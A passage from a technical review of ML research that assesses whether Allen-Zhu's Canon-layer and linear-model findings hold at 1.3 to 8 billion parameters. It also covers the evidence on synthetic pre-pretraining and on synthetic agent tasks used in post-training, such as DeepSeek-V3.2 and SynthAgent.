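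Allen-Zhu also expresses the gain as the share of training tokens saved. If the ordinary model trains on T tokens and the Canon model first matches the ordinary model's final MMLU score after t tokens, the saving is 1 − t/T. At 8 billion parameters, the Canon model caught up after about 720 billion of the trillion tokens, a saving of 27.7%, which he rounds to 30%. The saving is 32% at 3 billion parameters and 25% at 1.3 billion. MMLU scores move by 2 to 3 points between checkpoints, so the estimates depend somewhat on how he reads the curves. At 8 billion parameters, different smoothing and a slightly different target score give 25% to 34%, and the estimates for the smallest models vary much more.

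Canon layers also make each training step slower. With the original code, steps took about 13% longer, so training on 30% fewer tokens would take about 20% less time. Faster code has since cut the slowdown to 2 to 3%.

A weak baseline can make a new design look good. Allen-Zhu cites a study of optimizers, the algorithms that update a model's parameters, in which claimed savings of 29 to 50% fell to at most 9% against well-tuned baselines. His own baseline seems strong. On ten benchmarks that Nvidia also reports, his ordinary 8-billion-parameter transformer scores about 62.6, while Nvidia's model of the same size, trained on the same amount of the same data, scores 60.1. Adding Canon layers raises his score to about 63.6, slightly above the 63.2 of Llama 3.1 8B, which trained on about 15 times as many tokens. That one-point gain is much smaller than the spread in scores across web corpora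 in Nvidia's runs.

Most surprisingly, adding Canon layers brought GLA and GDN within 0.3 points of each other, although GDN led at every size without them. The change in the benchmark averages was small at 8 billion parameters, where GDN's lead fell only from 0.4 points to 0.2, and GDN kept a one-point lead on MMLU. With Canon layers, the two models' training losses nearly coincided, down to the small rises and falls from batch to batch. This is better evidence that the correction step in GDN's memory adds little once a model has Canon layers.

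### Recalling and combining facts in the prompt

On the standard benchmarks, GLA and GDN with Canon layers beat even the transformers with Canon layers at every size. These benchmarks largely test stored knowledge, so the result agrees with Capo, where linear models stored more facts per parameter. Allen-Zhu therefore also tested whether the models could find information in the prompt.

He wrote five sentences that each give a person's birth year, mixed them with unrelated text from Wikipedia, and asked for one person's year. Guessing among the five years would be right 20% of the time. These are the results for the models with 8 billion parameters:

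| Tokens of unrelated text | Transformers | Linear models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | at least 99.1% | at least 99.1% |
| 500 | at least 99.5% | 94.9 to 98.2% |
| 2,000 | above 97% | at most 68.2% |
| 4,000 | 94.6% with Canon layers | at most 50.2% |

Smaller linear models did worse. With 500 tokens of unrelated text, the weakest 1.3-billion-parameter linear model scored 72.5%, while transformers of every size stayed at or above 99.5%. The smaller linear models had trained on longer passages than the transformers, which should have helped them. These models all had far more memory than they needed to store five names and years.

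At 4,000 tokens, the whole prompt can slightly exceed the 4,096-token context used to train the transformers. This may be one reason the ordinary 1.3-billion-parameter transformer fell to 39.8% at that length. The Canon version scored 93.1%, but it also used a reduced form of the usual rotary position encoding, and the reduction probably helps with overlong prompts.

The common "needle in a haystack" recall test does not detect the weakness. It hides a sentence about a magic number in a long text and asks for the number. With 500 tokens of other text, every model scored at least 99.4%. Allen-Zhu's explanation is that the magic number, unlike an ordinary birth year, stands out from the surrounding text, so even a compressed memory keeps it. Developers who rely on such tests could therefore overestimate how reliably a linear model will use a document it has just read.

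Nearly all the larger models also failed the two-hop birth-year question, on which academic-scale models could only guess. Even with no unrelated text and an input of about 100 tokens, every configuration except the 8-billion-parameter transformers scored within 5 points of the 33.3% expected from guessing. Those transformers reached about 50%, but most of their lead disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text were added. Allen-Zhu reports that mixing attention with linear layers gave no better results, and neither did changing the wording or the kind of fact.

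These were base models, and the prompts included no worked examples. The format can't be the whole problem, because the same models answered the one-step question almost perfectly when it ended the same way. But the *ImplicitHop* tests showed that much larger, post-trained models can combine two facts from the prompt.

### Predictions and outcomes

Allen-Zhu lists the laboratory findings that the large runs bear on. The table condenses his list and adds a verdict on each.

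| Laboratory finding | At academic scale | At 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and 1 to 2 trillion tokens | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canon layers improve transformers | No clear gain | Gain in every matched comparison | Confirmed |
| With Canon layers, a quarter of the usual rotary encoding works better on overlong texts | Seen | Seen, but he changed both features together | Partly confirmed |
| Added Canon layers help GLA most | Not visible | GLA gains most, then GDN, then Mamba2 | Partly confirmed |
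| With Canon layers, GLA matches GDN and beats Mamba2 | All within the noise | Seen on standard benchmarks | Partly confirmed |
| A low-rank output gate improves GLA and GDN | Not visible | Seen only in runs he does not report | Untested |
| Linear models are worse at retrieving facts from the prompt | Gap within 500 tokens | Gap persists | Confirmed |
| Linear models learn multi-hop reasoning more slowly | All models near chance | Almost all models near chance | Untested |

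The order of the gains in the third row, "GLA, then GDN, then Mamba2", seems to conflict with Allen-Zhu's small-network results. He presents it as a finding that the small networks had already produced, but in Part 4.1 he writes that GDN benefits least from Canon layers and calls its improvement marginal, while Mamba2 improves notably on two tasks. On that description, the small-network results have GLA in the right place but GDN and Mamba2 reversed.

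The fourth row is only partly confirmed because a tie is hard to establish. With differences of a few tenths of a point and no repeated seeds, the runs could have missed a small advantage for GDN. In the small networks, GLA with Canon layers hadn't clearly beaten Mamba2 either, since it trailed on Mano.

The last row is the most relevant to the claim that linear models reason less deeply, which was the clearest difference in the laboratory. Nearly all the models are guessing there, as they were at academic scale, so Allen-Zhu is right not to count their similar scores as evidence against the prediction, but the scores don't support it either.

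### How much weight the test can bear

Whether these results count as predictions depends on their dates. Part 4.1 first appeared on May 2, 2025, and Allen-Zhu released the 16 large transformers on July 23. One 8-billion-parameter run on 512 GPUs takes a little over three days, so he could have done all the transformer runs after publishing the claim about Canon layers, but he doesn't say when they began. It is less certain that the claim that GLA matches GDN came before the large runs. He added the GDN experiments to Part 4.1 only in its second version, whose date he doesn't give, and released the large linear runs on December 9, 2025. The current version of Part 4.1 already mentions preliminary results from the larger runs.

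Allen-Zhu ran both the small and the large experiments, so it is important that others can check his work. He has published the training recipes, the results and the transformer models. The weights of the 48 linear models are not public, so anyone checking them would have to train the models again.

Some of the evidence is also missing. He developed the improved GLA and GDN partly in runs of 1 to 3 billion parameters that compared them with the originals, but reports no numbers from those runs. In the large runs, the new gate and the reallocated parameters always appear together. For the models that mix attention with linear layers, he reports only the outcome.

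The large runs used both more tokens and a better corpus than the academic-scale runs, and Allen-Zhu acknowledges that he can't tell which change made the gain from Canon layers visible. The evidence that the layers help still holds, because each large comparison uses the same data for the models being compared, but the uncertainty weakens the advice a small research group might draw from it. If better data was enough, a group could see such differences with 100 billion tokens of a better corpus instead of a trillion.

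Allen-Zhu goes further and concludes that small synthetic tasks are better than real pretraining for comparing architectures. The difference in compute supports his conclusion. One synthetic run takes about 10 to 128 GPU-hours, while a real run takes about 7,000 at 1.3 billion parameters and 40,000 at 8 billion. The 64 large runs used about 1.2 million GPU-hours in total, enough for at least 9,000 synthetic runs, and he used roughly another million to develop the linear designs.

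This conclusion makes the laboratory hard to refute. If a real run that agrees is treated as confirmation, and one that shows no difference is dismissed as too insensitive, real training can never contradict a synthetic result. The birth-year test avoids this problem because it can detect the predicted gap. A similar test of multi-hop reasoning would add enough two-step questions to the pretraining text of matched transformers and linear models for at least one design to learn the skill. If the linear models learned it as quickly as the transformers, that would count against the laboratory.

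Other researchers provide some support, but it is uneven. For retrieval, Allen-Zhu cites Nvidia's comparison of 8-billion-parameter models, in which Mamba2 had trouble looking up phone book entries even after training on 3.5 trillion tokens, and mixing in attention helped. No other group appears to have published a replication of the Canon gain, although the search for one was limited.

Two much larger open models include short convolutions. Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters with 41 billion active for each token, has them in every block, according to Raschka, who writes about model architectures. According to *Inkling*, a blog post by the company noze, they come after the key and value projections in attention and on the residual branches, which carry each layer's output back into the main stream. Allen-Zhu says Marin 535B uses a similar arrangement, with a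 convolution on the keys. These positions partly overlap with his.

Both models came out after Allen-Zhu published Canon layers, but similar convolutions date back to at least 2021, so the developers may have taken the idea from elsewhere. Their choice suggests that experienced teams thought local mixing was worth adding at hundreds of billions of parameters. Measuring how much the convolutions help these models would require training matching versions without them, as Allen-Zhu did at 8 billion parameters.

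## Using synthetic tasks as training data for real models

Findings from synthetic tasks can hold for real models even if training on those tasks doesn't improve them. For example, Allen-Zhu's experiments with shuffled rings of names correctly predicted that Canon layers would improve transformers with 8 billion parameters, but this doesn't mean that training on the rings would improve a language model. Researchers have trained models on generated tasks both before any ordinary text and in post-training. The benefit of doing so before ordinary text has largely disappeared under closer comparison, while the evidence for a benefit in post-training is much better.

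### Brackets and automata before text

Pre-pretraining is a phase of training on generated sequences that comes before pretraining on natural text. The hope is that it teaches a network general habits, such as tracking nested structure or working out a rule from examples, so that it needs less text to learn a language. Researchers have used several kinds of sequence:

- **Nested brackets.** In a string such as ([()][]), every opening bracket has a partner that closes it. Michael Hu and co-authors (2025) got their best results with 128 types of bracket that could close in any order.
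- **Cellular automata.** A program fills a 12 × 12 grid with ten colours and then updates all the cells repeatedly. Each cell's new colour depends on its neighbours, according to a rule that a small neural network with random weights supplies. Written out one after another, the grids form a long sequence, and a model can predict the next grid only by working out the rule from the earlier ones. Dan Lee and co-authors (2026) introduced this method.
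- **Procedural tasks.** These include copying, sorting and looking up an item that appeared earlier in the sequence.

The synthetic sequences have their own small vocabulary, so before pretraining starts, researchers replace the token embedding table and the output layer and keep only the layers in between.

Early reports were encouraging. Lee and co-authors trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 164 million automaton tokens before training it on natural text, and its perplexity was 5.7% lower than without the automaton tokens. For a 400-million-parameter model, the reduction was 8.6%. In Hu and co-authors' largest experiment, with a billion-parameter model and 1.6 billion tokens of text, synthetic data lowered perplexity by about 2%, which is a reduction of only about 0.6% in the loss.

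### Extra computation or a share of the budget

These gains may come from the synthetic data or from a weak baseline, and they may not justify the extra computation. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, tested both points on models of up to 881 million parameters, using two comparisons. In the additive comparison, both models train on the same amount of natural text, and one also trains on synthetic data. In the compute-matched comparison, both models use the same total number of arithmetic operations, so the model that trains on brackets has fewer operations left for text.

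Stern and colleagues first reproduced Lee and co-authors' experiment with a 400-million-parameter model and about 9 billion tokens of text, and the automaton phase lowered perplexity by 5.4%. They then drew the random starting values of the token vectors with a standard deviation of 0.02 instead of 1. This improved the model *without* the synthetic phase by 9.0%, and the models with and without that phase became indistinguishable. The synthetic phase may have been partly making up for poor starting values. Stern and colleagues did not search again for the best amount of automaton data under the new setting, so this run alone doesn't show that the method is useless.

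The additive comparison used a 336-million-parameter model and tuned each method separately. With 50 or 100 million tokens of natural text, models trained with added brackets or automata beat the best model trained without them. The best automaton run at 50 million tokens used ten times as many synthetic tokens as natural ones. At a billion tokens of text, the advantage disappeared under the initialization that worked best but remained under two others. Accuracy on BLiMP, a test of English grammar, stayed about the same even where the loss improved.

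In the compute-matched comparison, training with the synthetic phase never gave the best result. The table shows loss on unseen web text in bits per byte (lower is better) for three compute budgets. Stern and colleagues searched for the best model size separately for each method and budget, and averaged results over three seeds.

| Use of the budget | 1 × 10¹⁸ operations | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 9 × 10¹⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
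| Natural text only | 0.9794 | 0.9234 | 0.8733 |
| 5% on automata, then text | 0.9830 | 0.9272 | 0.8765 |
| 5% on brackets, then text | 0.9828 | 0.9270 | 0.8763 |
| 5% on looking up declared names, then text | 0.9827 | 0.9265 | 0.8758 |

The differences are tiny, but the first row gives a rough way to interpret them. In that row, the loss falls by about 11% as computation grows ninefold. On that curve, a model trained with 5% less computation would have a loss of about 0.982, 0.926 and 0.876 at the three budgets. The models with a synthetic phase had the same or slightly higher loss, so by this measure the phase helped no more than leaving that computation unused.

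Pre-pretraining should look best when natural text is scarce, because the alternative is to read the same text again. Stern and colleagues gave models only 100 million tokens of text and 10¹⁸ operations. Rereading the text still beat all three synthetic curricula, whether they took 1%, 5% or 10% of the budget. Judging by the cost per token in their other runs, however, this budget pays for only about three passes through the text, and they cite an earlier finding that up to four passes are almost as good as fresh text. Repetition was therefore close to its most useful. The result may not extend to a model that has already read the same text fifty times. (Rewriting the text, covered earlier, is another way to get more from it.)

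In their largest comparison, they trained an 881-million-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, 500 million of which were synthetic in the test runs. Neither brackets nor automata improved the loss or the average score on 22 benchmarks, which was 0.263 without synthetic data, 0.264 with brackets and 0.262 with automata.

Other studies that report larger benefits used different controls and measures. Earlier studies kept one initialization throughout, which hid how much the baseline could improve. They also restarted the optimizer partway through the natural-text control to match the synthetic runs, and Stern and colleagues found that such a restart made the control worse. Riazhskykh and co-authors reproduced the bracket gain under the original conditions, but not consistently across model sizes, tokenizers and languages. Yamaguchi and co-authors (2026) report benchmark gains at larger scale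 but do not claim lower loss.

The evidence therefore contradicts the claim that pre-pretraining is a better use of computation than natural text, as measured by loss in models slightly below academic scale. The question is still open for benchmarks. In Stern and colleagues' runs, some individual task scores rose and others fell, and a few benchmark averages improved at the smallest budget. But devoting the same share of that budget to a different collection of web text gave similar gains, which suggests that the synthetic structure did not cause them.

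### What carries over to English

A synthetic phase can help only if something it teaches survives the switch to text. Stern and colleagues used a single vocabulary for all of a model's data so they could keep testing it on the synthetic sequences during pretraining. Its loss on those sequences began to rise as soon as training on natural text began. Loss on code rose in the same way, even though ordinary text uses many of the same words. When synthetic data instead made up 5% of every batch, the models kept the synthetic skill and improved at it, but their loss on web text did not clearly improve.

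Stern and colleagues think the loss rises because pretraining gradually overwrites what the models learned in the synthetic phase. They may be right, but in the counting experiments a model could stop doing something and still relearn it quickly. Briefly retraining the models on brackets, and comparing them with models that had never seen any, would show how much they had retained.

Older work measures how much a network trained on brackets has in common with one trained on English. In *Transfer of Structural Knowledge from Synthetic Languages*, Budnikov and Yamshchikov (2025) pretrained 8-million-parameter models on three bracket languages: properly nested brackets, brackets that close in any order, and a new language in which each block of 16 tokens also uses only eight bracket types. They froze most of each network and adapted the rest to simple English stories. The model pretrained on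 the new language transferred best. When the token vectors, normalization layers and last transformer layer were trainable, it reached a loss of 2.0 on English, compared with 2.4 for the other two and 1.2 for a model trained on English from scratch.

In their second test, the models chose between two words, such as "before" and "after" in "She ate breakfast … she went to school". On average, the best bracket model gave the right word about 1.3 times the probability of the wrong one, and the model trained from scratch gave it about 1.6 times. Neither comparison includes a frozen network with random weights, so some of the apparent transfer might come from the trainable parts alone. Other researchers have found that a random transformer can solve some algorithmic tasks when only its token vectors are trained. Because most of the network stayed frozen, the experiment measures shared structure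 and doesn't show whether a bracket phase followed by full training on English would help.

Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) nonetheless argue for starting with synthetic tasks. In *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go*, they claim that predicting web text teaches a model shallow correlations that later reinforcement learning can't fully remove. They propose training a model by reinforcement learning from the start, on synthetic tasks with a small vocabulary, and then moving it to natural language. Seungwook Han and Pulkit Agrawal, two of the paper's four authors, later worked on the cellular-automaton study.

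Han and colleagues' evidence is indirect. On a small Go board, a program that learned only by reinforcement learning won 66% of its games against one that had first imitated strong players, and 92% when training held the imitator closer to its original style. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, imitating bare answers before reinforcement learning lowered accuracy on new vector problems to 80%, against 93% for reinforcement learning alone. But that model had already been pretrained on ordinary text, so the experiment tests training choices made after pretraining. Han and colleagues leave transfer from synthetic tasks to language as an open question.

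### Synthetic tasks for agents

Late in training, developers use synthetic tasks to teach a model to act as an agent, which means calling tools such as databases or search engines over many steps. These tasks are synthetic in a looser sense than the invented grammars, because language models write them. They are useful because developers can grade the results with a program or a checklist.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a large example. A model acting as an agent fills a small database, for example with hotels and restaurants, and writes tools for querying it. It then writes a task, a solution that may use only those tools, and a program that checks the solution. It makes the task harder in rounds. One task, which is hard to solve but easy to check, asks for a three-day trip from Hangzhou with no repeated city, hotel or restaurant, where the price of the second night's hotel determines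 how much the traveller may spend on meals.

DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. Removing tasks that are too hard for the model is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' advice to train at the "edge of competence". The remaining tasks were still difficult. On a random sample of 50, DeepSeek's earlier model, V3.2-Exp, succeeded on 12% of single attempts, and the best of three competing models succeeded on 62%.

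To isolate the effect of these tasks, DeepSeek took V3.2 after supervised fine-tuning and applied reinforcement learning on the synthetic tasks alone, without long written reasoning. It then tested the model on three tool-use benchmarks whose environments were absent from the training. In τ²-bench the model serves customers, while MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe test a wide range of tools. The company reports substantial improvements over the fine-tuned model on all three. V3.2-Exp, whose reinforcement learning used only search and coding environments, did not improve on these benchmarks. This second comparison is less controlled, because V3.2-Exp is a separate release and may differ in other ways. The finished V3.2 scores higher still, but its training included many other kinds of data.

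*Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Its system, SynthAgent, has 15,096 tasks, each with its own set of about four fictional tools. Another language model makes up the tools' replies and keeps a list of earlier ones, so that the same call gets the same answer. The user is also simulated.

The main technique is to leave information out of the instructions. A request might say only that a checkout service is returning errors again. The user knows that a new version has just gone live and that the server ran out of memory, but reveals this only if the model asks. The reward is zero if the model does something forbidden, such as rebooting a database server. Otherwise it is the average of the fraction of subgoals the model completed and the fraction of necessary questions it asked. A language model does the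 grading.

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on τ²-bench's three kinds of business and on the multi-turn part of BFCL, another tool-use benchmark.

| Model | Airline | Telecom | Retail | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, no further training | 15.0 | 8.8 | 32.5 | 28.1 |
| 8B, mathematics and search problems only | 22.0 | 26.1 | 38.2 | 37.9 |
| 8B, tool tasks with full instructions | 22.0 | 28.9 | 35.3 | 39.1 |
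| 8B, SynthAgent's tool tasks with missing details | 34.5 | 38.2 | 57.2 | 42.6 |
| Qwen3 32B, no further training | 22.5 | 27.6 | 44.7 | 39.3 |

The second row is the important control because SynthAgent's training mix also contains about 4,000 mathematics and search problems, which alone account for much of the improvement over the starting model. The tool tasks add another 12 to 19 points on τ²-bench and about 5 on BFCL, but only when details are missing. The 14-billion-parameter version averaged 46.3% over all seven test sets, compared with 36.0% for the ordinary 32-billion-parameter model and 49.7% for one with 235 billion. SynthAgent's models also did well on mathematics and search, but Lyu and colleagues ran no such control for those tests, so the tool tasks may not be the reason.

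Two groups found that reinforcement learning on synthetic agent tasks improves models on tests that other people built. This confirms the claim for tool use, by the standard used for laboratory findings. It doesn't yet show that models improve with real customers, because language models play the customers in τ²-bench too. Lyu and colleagues write that several leading developers rely mainly on synthetic data for this stage, but those developers haven't released it, so outsiders can't repeat their training.

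### Why late might be better than early

One plausible explanation is that a model in post-training has already learned language. It can follow an instruction and has learned what a hotel is, so a synthetic task only has to teach it to choose what to do next. The task also resembles the work the model will do later. By contrast, a model trained first on brackets must then learn English with a new vocabulary, and almost none of its remaining training involves brackets.

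The evidence for this hypothesis is mixed. In SynthAgent's favour, tasks with full instructions added almost nothing, while tasks that required questions helped most on τ²-bench, where the model also has to get information from a customer. But Lyu and colleagues give a different reason for leaving details out. With full instructions, a model's attempts at a task all look alike, so their rewards barely differ and reinforcement learning has little to learn from. Their experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. Vocabulary can't be the whole problem with early training, because code shares its tokens with ordinary text and an early phase of training on code didn't lower the loss.

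The evaluations also differed. Stern and colleagues judged brackets mainly by their effect on predicting general web text, whereas DeepSeek and SynthAgent judged tool tasks by performance on other tool tasks, where a narrow benefit would be easier to detect. No study appears to have tested the same synthetic tasks at different points in training. A fair test would be to write out SynthAgent's tasks and solutions as text, give matched models the same number of tokens of that text before, throughout or after pretraining, and compare the models on τ²-bench after identical post-training.
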